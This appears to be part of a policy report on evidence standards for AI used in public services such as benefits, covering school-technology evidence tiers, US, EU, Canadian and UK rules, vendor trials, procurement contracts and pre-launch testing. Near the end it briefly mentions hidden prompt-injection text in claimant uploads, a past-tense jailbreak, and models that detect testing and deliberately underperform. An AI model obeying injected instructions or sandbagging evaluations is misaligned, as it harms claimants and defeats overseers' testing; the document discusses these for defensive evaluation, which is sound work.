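| NICE framework | Whether the proof fits the product's function and risk | Dangers that arise from how a particular service uses the product | The buyer can ask for more evidence or decline; there is no automatic ban |
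| Maryland scale | The design of a study of any program | How well staff ran the program, rare harms | Studies below Level 3 do not count, and the program's effect stays "unknown" |

### What the tiers did in practice

Instructure's *2026 Evidence Report*, made with the nonprofit InnovateEDU, is the latest count of school products with evidence. It covers 150 of the classroom technologies that US schools used most between August and December 2025. Instructure (2026) found that 40% of the tools built for education had evidence that a recognized outside reviewer had matched to an ESSA tier. Only 2% reached Tier 1, while 5% were in Tier 2, 14% in Tier 3 and 19% in Tier 4. Of the general consumer tools that schools also use, 2% had such evidence.

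Nearly half of the graded education tools had the lowest grade, and 7% of all the education tools had evidence from an experiment or quasi-experiment. Government Technology's *Study Finds Most Common Ed-Tech Tools Not Backed by Evidence* reports that 21% of the 150 tools were in the top three tiers. That figure appears to cover only the education tools, in which case the share of all 150 is lower.

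Instructure, which made the count, is not neutral, because it gains when vendors feel short of evidence. It makes Canvas, a widely used platform for managing courses, and sells research to other companies under the name *Evidence as a Service*. Another of its sales pages invited vendors to "Meet ESSA requirements in weeks", which is enough time to produce a Tier 4 rationale but not to run a trial that follows students for a school year. The count does rely on public studies, however, so others could check it.

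The tiers may have encouraged companies to produce more research. K-12 Dive's *One in Four of the Most Accessed K-12 Student and Educator Focused* (2023) reports that an earlier count by the same company found just over a quarter of the most used products met ESSA requirements. The two counts used different lists of products, so the rise to 40% is only suggestive. If much of the new evidence is Tier 4, it also does little to show whether students learn more.

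Critics say almost any product can qualify for Tier 4. In Instructure's *Peerceptiv Foundational Evidence Study* (2025), a certificate for a tool that students use to assess one another's work, reviewers confirmed that the company had a well-defined, research-based logic model (an account of how the product should improve results) and that another study was planned or under way. Natalia Kucirkova and Michael Levine, who both work on children's educational media, argue in The Hechinger Report that the tier is too permissive because nobody checks the quality of the logic. Friedman (2024), in *Selecting Effective Edtech in the Age of AI*, notes that a product in the lowest tier may never have been tested itself.

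Checking the logic more carefully would help less than Kucirkova and Levine suggest. Justin Reich's website checklists did not work, but they would probably have earned Tier 4. The tier has a purpose, since a new product has to enter some schools before anyone can study it there. But the law sets no deadline for the promised study, so a company can keep the grade while the study stays "planned". An expiry date for the grade would fix much of this. For a tool that helps decide benefits or child custody, a rationale is a reason to run a test but should not be enough for deployment.

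### Where the tiers fit AI badly

A trial of a textbook remains informative for as long as schools use that edition. An AI vendor can replace the model overnight while keeping the product's name and evidence grade, so by the end of a three-year WWC review, the software under review could easily no longer exist. Even a change in the interface matters. A trial of the first version of Penda's clinical tool, for example, would have provided little evidence about the second.

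It makes sense to attach each grade to a named version of a tool and to list the changes that suspend it. Requiring a new trial after every update would be too strict, because part of a tool's benefit may come from how it fits into the work, which an update may not change. Mukundan and colleagues would require a fresh check when the model, the population or the workflow changes. If the model changes but the workflow doesn't, that check could begin by testing the new model on past cases and need not repeat the whole trial.

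A more serious gap is that a Tier 1 trial can miss rare harms. If a trial has 350 people and none of the 175 who get the tool suffers a serious harm, the true rate could still be 1.7%, since at that rate there is about a one in twenty chance that none of the 175 would be harmed. Across the invented agency's 120,000 claims a year, that rate would mean serious harm to about 2,040 people. Comparing the two groups helps only if they are very large. A trial needs about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious harm from 1 to 2 per 1,000 people.

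A product can also earn a top grade for improving one outcome while making another worse. An RCT of Michigan's fraud system that measured only the money recovered would probably have found a significant increase. Under tiers like ESSA's, that result would have counted as strong evidence for the system, even though it falsely accused people of fraud.

Buyers also tend to treat a grade as approval for any use. The federal guidance tries to prevent this by asking that a study's students and settings overlap with the buyer's, but a badge on a vendor's website leaves such conditions out. These conditions matter a great deal for AI because only six of the 32 new papers that Walker and colleagues accepted reported on studies in US primary or secondary schools, and most of the rest involved older students. Mukundan and colleagues make a related point about medicine. If patients do better when doctors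 use an AI diagnosis tool, the trial supports using the tool with doctors in that workflow. It does not justify using the tool without doctors, who may have been catching its mistakes.

### A ladder for AI

*The Evidence Ladder* (2025) proposes five levels of proof for AI systems that judge people. Level 1 consists of the developer's own tests and success stories. Level 2 adds simulations and tests on past cases, and Level 3 adds an audit by independent experts. Level 4 is a limited field trial with monitoring and a real option to withdraw the system. Level 5 is certification by a regulator or standards body, followed by continuous review.

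The minimum level of evidence rises with the stakes, as in NICE's framework. Study aids that a person can easily override need Level 2 or 3. Hiring screens need Level 3 and a monitored pilot. Welfare eligibility and grading systems, where errors are hard to reverse, need a Level 4 pilot and then Level 5. The proposal also includes a check at every level on whose cases supplied the evidence, since pilots often take place in well-funded hospitals and universities before the system spreads to poorer ones.

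The ladder's weak point is Level 4. Its checklist for a field trial covers who takes part, which outcomes to measure, complaints, meetings with staff and communities, and a rule for stopping, but it does not require a comparator. An agency could follow every item and learn only that things went reasonably well, which would be Level 2 at best on the Maryland scale. The ladder also goes from an expert audit to live decisions without a sandbox trial like the one in Colorado. For many public services no certifier exists yet, so an agency that took Level 5 literally could not deploy anything. A looser reading would let it accept a certificate backed by as little evidence as a Tier 4 badge.

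### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues at Ashoka University propose replacing the single grade with a "Validity Case", a written argument for each claim an institution makes about people based on an AI system's output. The institution must state the claim, show that its data measure what the claim is about, address rival explanations, show that the evidence applies to the people and setting involved, and say what use it justifies. It must also name who answers challenges and who can suspend the system.

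An assessor then reaches one of four findings. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient, the institution must gather more, narrow the use or wait. If the evidence supports a limited use, only that use may go ahead. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must stop relying on it and reconsider past decisions. The assessor does not average results across questions, so a strong result on one cannot make up for a serious weakness on another.

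Michigan's fraud system, with its rule about unanswered questionnaires, shows what this adds. A person may leave a questionnaire unanswered because they are hiding something or because they never saw it, and the record is the same either way. Mukundan and colleagues show in general terms that when two explanations predict the same data, more data of the same kind cannot settle which is true. Michigan could have learned nothing about intent from a million more unanswered questionnaires. An assessor would have had to reject the claim "this person committed fraud", but might have allowed "this person may have been overpaid" as a reason for an examiner to look at the file. ESSA's tiers don't make that distinction, because they grade the study of an effect without checking what the outcome means.

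The drawback is that so much depends on the assessor. Mukundan and colleagues set no universal threshold for accuracy, and they concede that a completed template alone gives no assurance. Nobody has yet tested whether different assessors would reach the same finding, or whether decisions would improve. An agency comparing six vendors would also find written assessments harder to rank than grades, and a well-paid consultant can probably write a persuasive case for a mediocre tool.

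The invented agency could use both approaches. Before any testing, it could use the Validity Case to define the claim as "this applicant probably does not qualify under the current rules" and to rule out words such as "dishonest" in the tool's drafts. It could then apply the WWC's rules to any study the vendor offers in support of that claim, and record the model version, offices and kinds of claimants for which the result holds.

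## What the rules already require and who should supply the proof

Several governments already require some testing before agencies use AI on the public, so an agency rarely has to write its evidence standard from scratch. But an agency could comply with most of these rules without learning whether its system leaves people better off.

### The US memoranda

The main US rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency bases decisions about benefit claims, benefit fraud, diagnoses or bail on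 it, unless an official documents why a particular use does not qualify.

Before deployment, the agency must test the AI in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If it has no access to the model itself, it may send the model questions and observe the answers, or give the vendor test cases and collect the results. The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with its existing process. That is the right comparison, but OMB accepts "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so the agency can argue for the benefit in writing without measuring it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and offer people a human review and an appeal "when appropriate".

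Pilots are exempt if they are small and short and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. This exemption is sensible, because an agency that had to finish all the paperwork before a small trial might never run one. But OMB sets no numerical limits for "limited scale and duration", so an agency could keep calling a system a pilot while it handles thousands of claims. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must tell OMB within 30 days and recertify the waiver every year.

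M-25-21 would not have stopped Michigan's fraud system, because it binds federal agencies, not states, and its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

OMB's companion memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers purchases. Agencies must test what vendors offer before choosing, as far as practicable, and their contracts must let them regularly evaluate the system's performance, risks and effectiveness. These rules apply to solicitations issued since the end of September 2025 and to later renewals of older contracts. An agency could use them to measure effects on people but is not required to set up a comparison group.

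### Who decides what counts as high-impact

Agencies classify their own systems, and the results vary widely. In the 2025 inventories, the Department of Veterans Affairs labelled 59% of its AI uses high-impact, the Justice Department 36% and the Department of Homeland Security 23%. The Department of Health and Human Services gave that label to only two of its nearly 450 uses, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* One tool it did not label high-impact extracts details about the parents of separated migrant children from free-text notices. The department had labelled the same tool "safety-impacting" a year earlier, but now argues that the tool's output is not a principal basis for any decision.

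That may be a fair description of a tool that only finds names and dates. But if the tool misses a detail that a caseworker needed, it can still affect what happens to a child. Outsiders can hardly check the department's reasoning, because the published justification is about two sentences long.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to meet the requirements for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* surveyed 28 agencies about what they had done, and several did not respond. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses and pulled back four others. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department moved systems out of the high-impact category. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, although its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. Homeland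 Security and Justice had posted no update. Hardly any agency used a waiver, perhaps because reclassifying a system achieves the same result with less reporting.

Reclassification may become more common. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's review is the basis of the decision. The same argument would apply to the invented agency's tool, which drafts reasons for a caseworker to approve.

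OPM's argument depends on whether officials decide independently of the AI, which an agency could test. It could put wrong recommendations in a set of practice cases and count how many the officials catch. If they approve most of them, the AI is a principal basis for the decision, regardless of the written procedure. But an agency that has already classified the tool as low-impact has no duty to run that test. It would make more sense to presume that a tool is high-impact until such a test shows that officials decide independently.

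### Europe, Canada and Britain

The European Union's AI Act treats many systems used in schools, public benefits, policing and courts as high-risk. The supplier of such a system must manage its risks, test it against measures chosen in advance, document it and keep it suitably accurate. A public body that uses the system must assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use and monitor it afterwards. That assessment is a forecast, and the Act does not require anyone to compare people's outcomes under the system with outcomes under the old service.

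These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027, as the new date for the uses the Act lists as high-risk. The date for AI built into regulated products is August 2, 2028, according to another law firm, Garrigues. A European agency that buys a benefits tool now will have to write into the contract any requirements it wants met before then.

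Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making dates from 2019 and applies to federal departments. A department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. Level I is for decisions with small, reversible effects and Level IV for those with irreversible ones. The department must test for bias before launch. From Level II up, a qualified expert must review the system, and at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. After launch, the department monitors results and publishes information on how well the system serves the program's objectives. The directive also covers software that follows fixed rules, so it would have applied to a system like Michigan's in a Canadian federal department.

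Britain focuses on the best question, what effect an AI system has, but has the weakest means of making agencies answer it. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, which supplements the Treasury's evaluation manual, the Magenta Book, advises teams to consider an experiment first and use other methods if one is not feasible or appropriate. Because AI is digital, an agency can often control exactly who gets it and when, so the guidance suggests choosing at random who gets access, who gets it first, or who is encouraged to use it. It also advises teams to record precisely how the service works before the AI is introduced. But this is only advice, and the guidance acknowledges that few such evaluations of AI have taken place.

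The Cabinet Office, a British government department, requires every proposal that goes to its investment committee to have an evaluation plan, or a justification for not having one, before the committee approves the spending (Cabinet Office, 2026). However, a team can meet this requirement with a good plan and never act on the results.

| Rules | Before deployment | After deployment | Must anyone measure the effect on people? | Status in December 2026 |
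|---|---|---|---|---|
| US M-25-21 | Testing, impact assessment, review inside the agency | Monitoring, human review, appeals | No; a qualitative comparison is enough | In force; compliance deadline was April 3, 2026 |
| US M-25-22 | Tests of vendors' proposals where practicable | Regular evaluation under the contract | No comparison group required | In force for new contracts and renewals |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Supplier's tests and documents; rights assessment by public bodies | Monitoring by supplier and user | No | Start on December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
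| Canada's directive | Questionnaire, bias tests, expert review from Level II | Monitoring, published information on effectiveness | Partly; results, but no comparator | In force |
| UK guidance | Evaluation plan, with experiments considered first | Repeated evaluation | Advised, not required | Current guidance |

### The authority agencies already have

US agencies can run trials under existing law. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) shows that three older bodies of law already support measuring what AI does. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals, compare results with them and explain shortfalls. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to publish evaluation plans, and OMB's guidance on it treats RCTs and quasi-experiments as the gold standard for measuring impact. Procurement rules let the government inspect and test what it buys,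 and ask for a prototype first.

The usual methods of assessing AI cannot show what effects a system causes. A benchmark scores a model on a standard set of questions. In red teaming, testers try to make the system misbehave. An impact assessment sets out expected benefits and risks, and an audit checks a system already in use. Ho and colleagues compare these methods with three that public law supports.

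| Method | Usual stage | Measures a causal effect? | Period covered | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Before deployment | No | Short | Narrow |
| Red teaming | Before deployment | No | Short | Medium |
| Impact assessment | Before development | No | Medium | Broad |
| Audit | After deployment | No | Long | Broad |
| Pilot tests and RCTs | During deployment | Yes | Medium | Broad |
| Quality assurance | After deployment | No | Long | Medium |
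| Performance measurement | After deployment | No | Long | Medium |

The first four lack a control group, so even a good result cannot show whether, for example, a tool reduces misdiagnoses at a hospital. The "yes" for pilots is too generous, because a pilot in a single office without a comparison group shows no more about cause than an audit does. But quality assurance can measure an effect if the agency handles a random set of cases without the AI and has reviewers check both these and the cases handled with it.

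Agencies have hardly used these powers on AI. Ho and colleagues looked at the evaluation plans of nine departments and agencies, and eight had nothing on evaluating AI. Homeland Security reported 26 "rights-impacting" uses in 2024, including facial recognition and the screening of travelers, but its plan for 2025 does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". The exception, Veterans Affairs, planned to use past records and interviews to study how widely its services adopt digital health tools, including AI, but that study will not show whether patients benefit.

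Performance targets have not filled the gap. Homeland Security reported beating every target it had set for its system that flags travelers and cargo as possible threats. The targets included the system's uptime, the value of drugs seized and the number of travelers denied boarding. None covered false alarms, so wrongly stopping more travelers would have improved the score. The Social Security Administration made faster disability decisions a headline goal and promoted automation to achieve it, but did not say how it would check the accuracy of the automated steps.

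Existing law gives agencies the authority for better evaluation, as Ho and colleagues argue, but the mandate they also see in it is weak. Under the Evidence Act, an agency decides for itself which programs are significant enough to study, and a new administration can withdraw OMB's memoranda as easily as the last one did. For now, whether a federal agency measures the effect of its AI depends mostly on whether its leaders want to.

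### When the developer runs the trial

If the agency doesn't produce the evidence, the vendor usually will, and the vendor's results tend to be more favorable. In *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (2020), Rebecca Wolf and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared education studies from the What Works Clearinghouse. Effects were about 70% larger when developers had run or commissioned the study. The researchers also found evidence that the difference was not simply due to developers testing better programs.

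That gap could change a decision. If a vendor reports an effect of 0.20 SD and its study is inflated by the average amount, an independent trial would find about 0.12 SD. The adjustment is rough, since it comes from school programs and some developers' studies are sound. But an agency should not treat a vendor's figure as its best estimate of the effect.

Such a gap can appear even when every published trial is an honest RCT that meets the Clearinghouse's standards. Suppose a tutoring program truly raises scores by 0.10 SD, and its developer runs many trials, each with 200 students in the program and 200 without it. By chance, the estimates will vary around 0.10 with a standard deviation of about 0.10, and only about 17% of the trials will find a statistically significant benefit. If the developer publishes only those, the average published effect will be 0.25 SD, two and a half times the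 true effect.

Public registration remedies this problem. Before a trial starts, the researchers record who will take part, which outcome matters most and how they will analyze the results. A buyer can then see whether four other trials of the product went unreported. Registration also makes it harder to switch outcomes, for example by reporting caseworkers' speed instead of accuracy when accuracy failed to improve. But a developer can still choose an easy comparator or unusually keen offices, so a buyer has to read the plan.

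A developer can also bias a trial by giving staff more help than an ordinary customer would get. This is harder to judge, because a new tool may need that help to work at all. The developer should be free to train staff and fix faults during a trial, as long as it records how much help it gave and someone else does the random assignment, measures the outcomes and analyzes the results.

### Who pays the evaluator

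An outside evaluator may not be independent if the vendor chooses and pays it. Economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Ho and colleagues cite this study in support of third-party checks on AI. They also suggest that agencies make vendors hire outside evaluators, but the Gujarat result implies that the agency should choose the evaluator even if the vendor helps pay.

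The Education Endowment Foundation applies this principle in England. The charity, founded in 2011 with £125 million from the government, pays for trials of school programs. It appoints evaluators who are independent of the developer, publishes the plan in advance and reports the results whether or not they favor the program. Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis (2019) examined 141 large trials commissioned by the foundation and a US federal body, and found an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations. The margin of error was typically about 0.15 standard deviations either way, so many trials could not distinguish a useful program from a useless one. Independent funding removes a reason to exaggerate, but the trial also has to be large enough to give a clear answer.

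The American model is MDRC, a nonprofit that the Ford Foundation and federal agencies set up in the 1970s to test social programs, often with randomized controlled trials. Ho and colleagues want an "MDRC for AI" and a philanthropic fund to pay for trials that agencies cannot afford. They also suggest bringing in university experts on temporary assignments, which federal law already allows.

Agencies need the help. The Treasury has over 100,000 staff and fewer than five full-time evaluators. The Labor Department planned 26 evaluation projects for 2023 and 2024 but lists only two for 2026. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a small federal team that had completed more than 120 evaluations across government since 2015, no longer exists. The commission whose work led to the Evidence Act recommended letting agencies set aside a small part of program budgets for evaluation, but Congress left that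 out of the act.

Training existing staff is cheaper than hiring, but may not be enough. The Cabinet Office ran a randomised controlled trial of the first stage of its Evaluation Academy, which prepares analysts to teach evaluation to colleagues. The course made the analysts more confident and gave them more contacts, but did not measurably improve their technical knowledge. An agency whose staff have only taken a course should have an experienced evaluator check the design of its trial.

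States could more easily afford good trials if they shared the cost. Florida approved $4 million for its SNAP software. Spending 1% of that on evaluation would provide $40,000, too little for a serious field trial. If ten states buying similar tools each contributed that amount, they could pool $400,000 and run one trial across several of the states. The trial should include states with both high and low error rates.

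### What to put in the contract

A contract can take away a buyer's right to evaluate a product before using it. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that was about to license a new AI platform when someone noticed that the contract prohibited any "test or review" of it. The vendor removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations, which suggests it may have been standard wording that nobody had thought hard about. The school had experts in AI governance and its own AI committee, but a smaller agency without such experts might have signed the original contract.

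M-25-22 gives federal agencies some protection, but it covers some needs much better than others. State and local agencies have to negotiate their own protections.

| Term | What the buyer needs | What M-25-22 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Access for testers | The agency and evaluators of its choice can test the system before and after launch, with enough time and accounts | Vendors must give the access and time needed for independent evaluation |
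| Notice of model changes | Written notice before any change to the model, instructions or thresholds, and the option to keep the old version during a test | Agencies should consider asking for notice; OMB encourages performance standards for new versions and a return to the old one if they fail |
| Data for audit | A record for each case of the input, output, model version and final decision, in a format that others can read | Contracts must describe the vendor's testing and protect against lock-in; no specific duty to keep records of each case |
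| Right to publish | The agency and its evaluators can release methods and results, including bad ones | Contracts may not stop agencies from disclosing tests and results internally |
| Right to stop | The agency can switch the system off at once, without a penalty, and keep its data | Agencies should set criteria for ending use where practicable |

Access to a model does little to help an agency evaluate it if the vendor has already seen the test data. M-25-22 therefore tells agencies to use their own data for independent evaluations, keep it from the vendor and make it as similar as possible to real cases. M-25-21 is less strict and lets an agency without access to the model give its test data to the vendor and accept the results. An agency that has to share its data should use those cases only once, since the vendor could tune the next version to them.

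The notice clause should cover more than changes to the model, because a vendor can also change how a benefits tool behaves by rewriting its instructions or lowering the score at which it flags a claim. Notice of every trivial fix would overwhelm the agency, so the contract could define a small set of past cases and require a full retest only if the tool's answers on them change by more than an agreed amount. Medical device regulators can similarly approve certain kinds of change in advance.

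The largest gap in the federal terms is the lack of a right to publish results. If an agency can share a bad result only internally, another state may buy the same tool and repeat the failure. Ho and colleagues want OMB to clarify that "internal" disclosure includes outside evaluators working for the agency, and want lawmakers to make bans on testing unenforceable for AI that affects rights or safety. Those changes would help, but buyers of later versions would learn more from a clause that also allows public release. The vendor can reasonably ask for time to correct factual errors and to protect personal data and trade secrets, but it should not be able to block publication.

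The right to stop using a tool also reduces the evidence an agency needs before launch. In the earlier example, the agency had to be 75% sure that a tool was good if a bad one would stay in use for 12 months, but only 43% sure if it could remove the tool within three months. A clause that allows immediate shutdown makes the shorter period possible if the agency has the data to notice the problem and enough staff to do the work without the tool.

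### Does this favor large vendors?

Evidence has a fixed cost, so requiring it burdens small companies more. A $300,000 trial costs a vendor with sales of $100 million 0.3% of a year's revenue, but it costs one with sales of $1 million 30%. If every bidder must have completed an independent trial, an agency could be left choosing among three large companies. A start-up that could not afford a trial may have a better product than one of them.

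Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Digital Omnibus mostly delayed them without fixing this. The Omnibus did simplify some obligations for smaller organizations, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* (2026) notes. Such simplification makes more sense for documentation than for testing. A wrongful refusal hurts a claimant just as much when the vendor is small, so the agency should not accept weaker proof from a small company.

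The agency can, however, pay for the proof itself. It could test every bidder's tool on the same past claims, which costs each vendor little, and then fund a field trial of the best two or three. Sharing one comparison group makes this cheaper. With 1,000 claimants per group, three separate trials would need 6,000 people because each needs its own group without a tool, while one trial of all three tools would need 4,000. The agency would pay for trials of some tools it never buys, but that costs much less than deploying the wrong one across a whole service.

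A market without evidence also favors large vendors, because buyers who cannot compare results will often choose a vendor with a familiar name, a long client list or an existing contract. Ho and colleagues expect evaluation to shift competition from marketing to performance. That would help small companies with better tools. Under M-25-22, agencies should already seek out new entrants where appropriate and test proposals before awarding a contract. Whether small vendors benefit will depend on who pays for the trials, because an agency that demands independent trials but offers no money or test data will mostly get proposals from companies that already have both.

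## Testing the system on past cases and in silent runs

Once a contract gives testers access, an agency can learn a lot about a tool before it affects anyone's benefits. The cheapest tests run the tool on past cases. A silent run then uses live cases, but no caseworker sees or acts on the output. Both methods measure whether the output is right, but not what caseworkers will do with it.

### Fixing the use and choosing the cases

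The agency has to decide what the tool is for before it can say what counts as an error. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, suggest starting with the people who will use the tool, be responsible for it or be affected by its decisions. Evaluators then turn each concern into something they can observe. In their example, a publicly owned railway wants AI to rank job applicants, and a manager's worry about extra work for staff becomes a measure of productivity. The evaluators also note which questions they can answer from the model's output and which require watching the tool in use. This exercise makes it harder for an agency to pick whichever measure looks best, but it produces no evidence about performance.

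If the hypothetical agency uses its tool only to flag applicants who probably do not qualify, the right answer for each test case is whether the applicant was eligible, given the documents available at the time.

Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for tests on the agency's own cases, partly because the official answers can be wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. On 47% of the questions, all twelve were correct, so those questions could not show which models were better. All twelve missed 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the official answer to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. Its judgment could also be mistaken, but a buyer should give little weight to a gap of a point or two between models.

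Retrospective validation means running the system on past cases with known outcomes. The agency should draw a random sample of recent claims, because cases that staff pick by hand tend to be clearer than usual. It should remove the decision and anything else staff wrote after the point when the system would run, and it should withhold the cases from the developer. The result shows how accurate the system is on the kind of claim the agency handles, provided the agency knows the right answers.

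### How many flags are right

Testers usually measure the two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of ineligible claims that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of eligible claims that it leaves alone. Suppose a vendor tests a tool on 1,000 claims, half of them ineligible, and reports 90% for both measures. The tool flagged 450 of the 500 ineligible claims and 50 of the 500 eligible ones. Of its 500 flags, 450 were right, so its positive predictive value (PPV) was 90%.

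At the invented agency only 10% of claims are ineligible. The same tool would flag 10,800 of the 12,000 ineligible claims and also 10,800 of the 108,000 eligible ones, so its PPV would be only 50%. In general,

PPV = (sensitivity × r) / (sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r))

where r is the share of claims that are ineligible.

| Share of claims that are ineligible | PPV with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity |
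|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 3% | 22% |
| 1% | 8% |

A vendor may have a good reason to use a balanced test set, because 1,000 random claims would contain only about 100 ineligible ones, too few to measure sensitivity precisely. The agency just has to recalculate the PPV for its own service.

Whether 50% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If a caseworker can clear a false flag in five minutes, clearing all 10,800 takes 900 hours a year. If a flag stops payment, 10,800 eligible people have to wait for their money.

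The agency also needs these figures for each group of claimants. A tool with 90% specificity overall might have only 80% for people who submit documents in a foreign language, and would then wrongly flag one in five eligible claimants in that group.

### Errors too rare for the test set

A small test set can miss rare errors. Suppose the agency runs the tool on 300 past claims and finds no serious error, such as an invented reason for refusal. The true rate of serious errors could still be about 1%, or 1,200 claims a year. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 300 claims is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%.

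As a rule of thumb, finding no errors in n random cases rules out an error rate above 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error, or three months of the agency's claims. Even then, the tool could make 12 serious errors a year. If an expert needs 15 minutes to check each case, the test takes 7,500 hours, or more than four years of one person's work. The rule also applies to each type of claim. If only 30 of the 300 test claims came with foreign-language documents, the tool could be making serious errors in nearly 10% of such claims.

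Few agencies will check 30,000 cases by hand. They can find more errors per hour by concentrating on the outputs that could do the most damage, such as drafts that recommend refusal. They should still check a random sample of the other outputs to estimate the overall error rate. Errors too rare for the test to detect will show up only after launch, if at all.

### Checking consistency and probing for misuse

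A language model can give different answers to the same case. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two checks from psychological testing: repeating the same prompt, and changing details that should not matter. For a benefit claim, those details might include the claimant's name or the order of the documents.

A high score on a single try can hide this problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The 86% is close to what we would expect if the errors were spread thinly over many families, since a model with a 97% chance of success on each of four tries would get all four right 89% of the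 time.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so their figures do not measure how often a model makes mistakes in routine office work. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which should concern an agency whose claimants send photographs of payslips.

Inconsistency is also unfair, because two people with the same facts may get different decisions. The agency can check for it with little effort by running 500 past claims five times each. It doesn't need to know the right answers, because if the tool gives conflicting answers about eligibility on the same claim, at least one of them is wrong. But consistent answers can also be wrong, as they were under Michigan's fraud rules.

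Testers should also try to make the tool misbehave. A claimant could hide text in an uploaded document that instructs the model to approve the claim, and a caseworker under pressure to cut spending could ask it to find grounds for refusal. A successful attack reveals a weakness that the agency can fix, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the tool is safe. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the results depend on who does the testing, how many rounds of attacks they try and which tools the model can use. In one study it cites, researchers got past a model's safeguards by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

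### The silent run

A silent run reveals problems that tests on past cases can miss, such as data that arrives too late or scans that the model cannot read. It also shows how many flags staff would have to handle each week.

The agency has to check some of the unflagged claims to learn how many ineligible ones the tool misses. Suppose a one-month silent run covers 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them ineligible. With the sensitivity and specificity above, the tool flags 1,800 claims, half of them wrongly, and misses 100 ineligible claims among the other 8,200. If staff check only the flagged claims, they will find that half were flagged wrongly, but they will not know whether the tool missed 100 ineligible claims or 1,000.

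Suppose they also check 400 of the unflagged claims at random and find five that are ineligible. Scaling this up gives an estimate of about 100 missed claims, but with so few cases the true number could be from about 30 to 240. That puts the tool's sensitivity between 79% and 96%. If that range is too wide to support a decision, the agency has to check more unflagged claims.

In some services, withholding the system's outputs during a silent run can do harm. If a child protection tool gives a very high score to a report that staff are about to close, someone may need to know. The agency should decide before the run which outputs would justify alerting someone, and count how often it sends such alerts.

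### Why good scores fail to carry over

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap," in which tests before deployment often fail to predict how AI behaves in the real world. In one study they cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

One cause is that testers often treat past decisions as the truth. The invented agency gets 10% of its decisions wrong. A tool that copied its staff perfectly would score 100% against those decisions and still be wrong on 12,000 claims a year, while a tool that was always right would score only 90%. To fix this, experienced staff should decide a sample of claims again without seeing the original decision or the tool's output. At least two people should judge each claim, because experts disagree. *Reliability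 is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns against mistaking a change of raters for a change in the system. It also points out that AI models used as judges can favor long answers or answers they wrote themselves.

In fraud detection and child protection, the outcome is often known only for people investigators chose to check. If they visited mostly single parents, most of the rule-breakers in the records will be single parents. A tool trained on these records partly learns whom investigators used to suspect, and it will score better for this when tested on the same records. Investigating a small random sample of everyone would correct the problem, but it would subject people to intrusive checks without any reason to suspect them.

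Scores are also too high when information about the answers leaks into the system. The developer may have trained the model on the test cases, or the case file may contain something that staff added after reaching a conclusion. A tool may also do worse in live use because the population differs from the one tested, as when a recession brings in claimants with more complicated work histories.

Some models also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that some models have deliberately underperformed in experiments. They worry mainly that testers will miss dangerous capabilities, and they give no example of a benefits tool that did this. A silent run is still a good safeguard, because the model receives real claims through the same channels it would use after launch.

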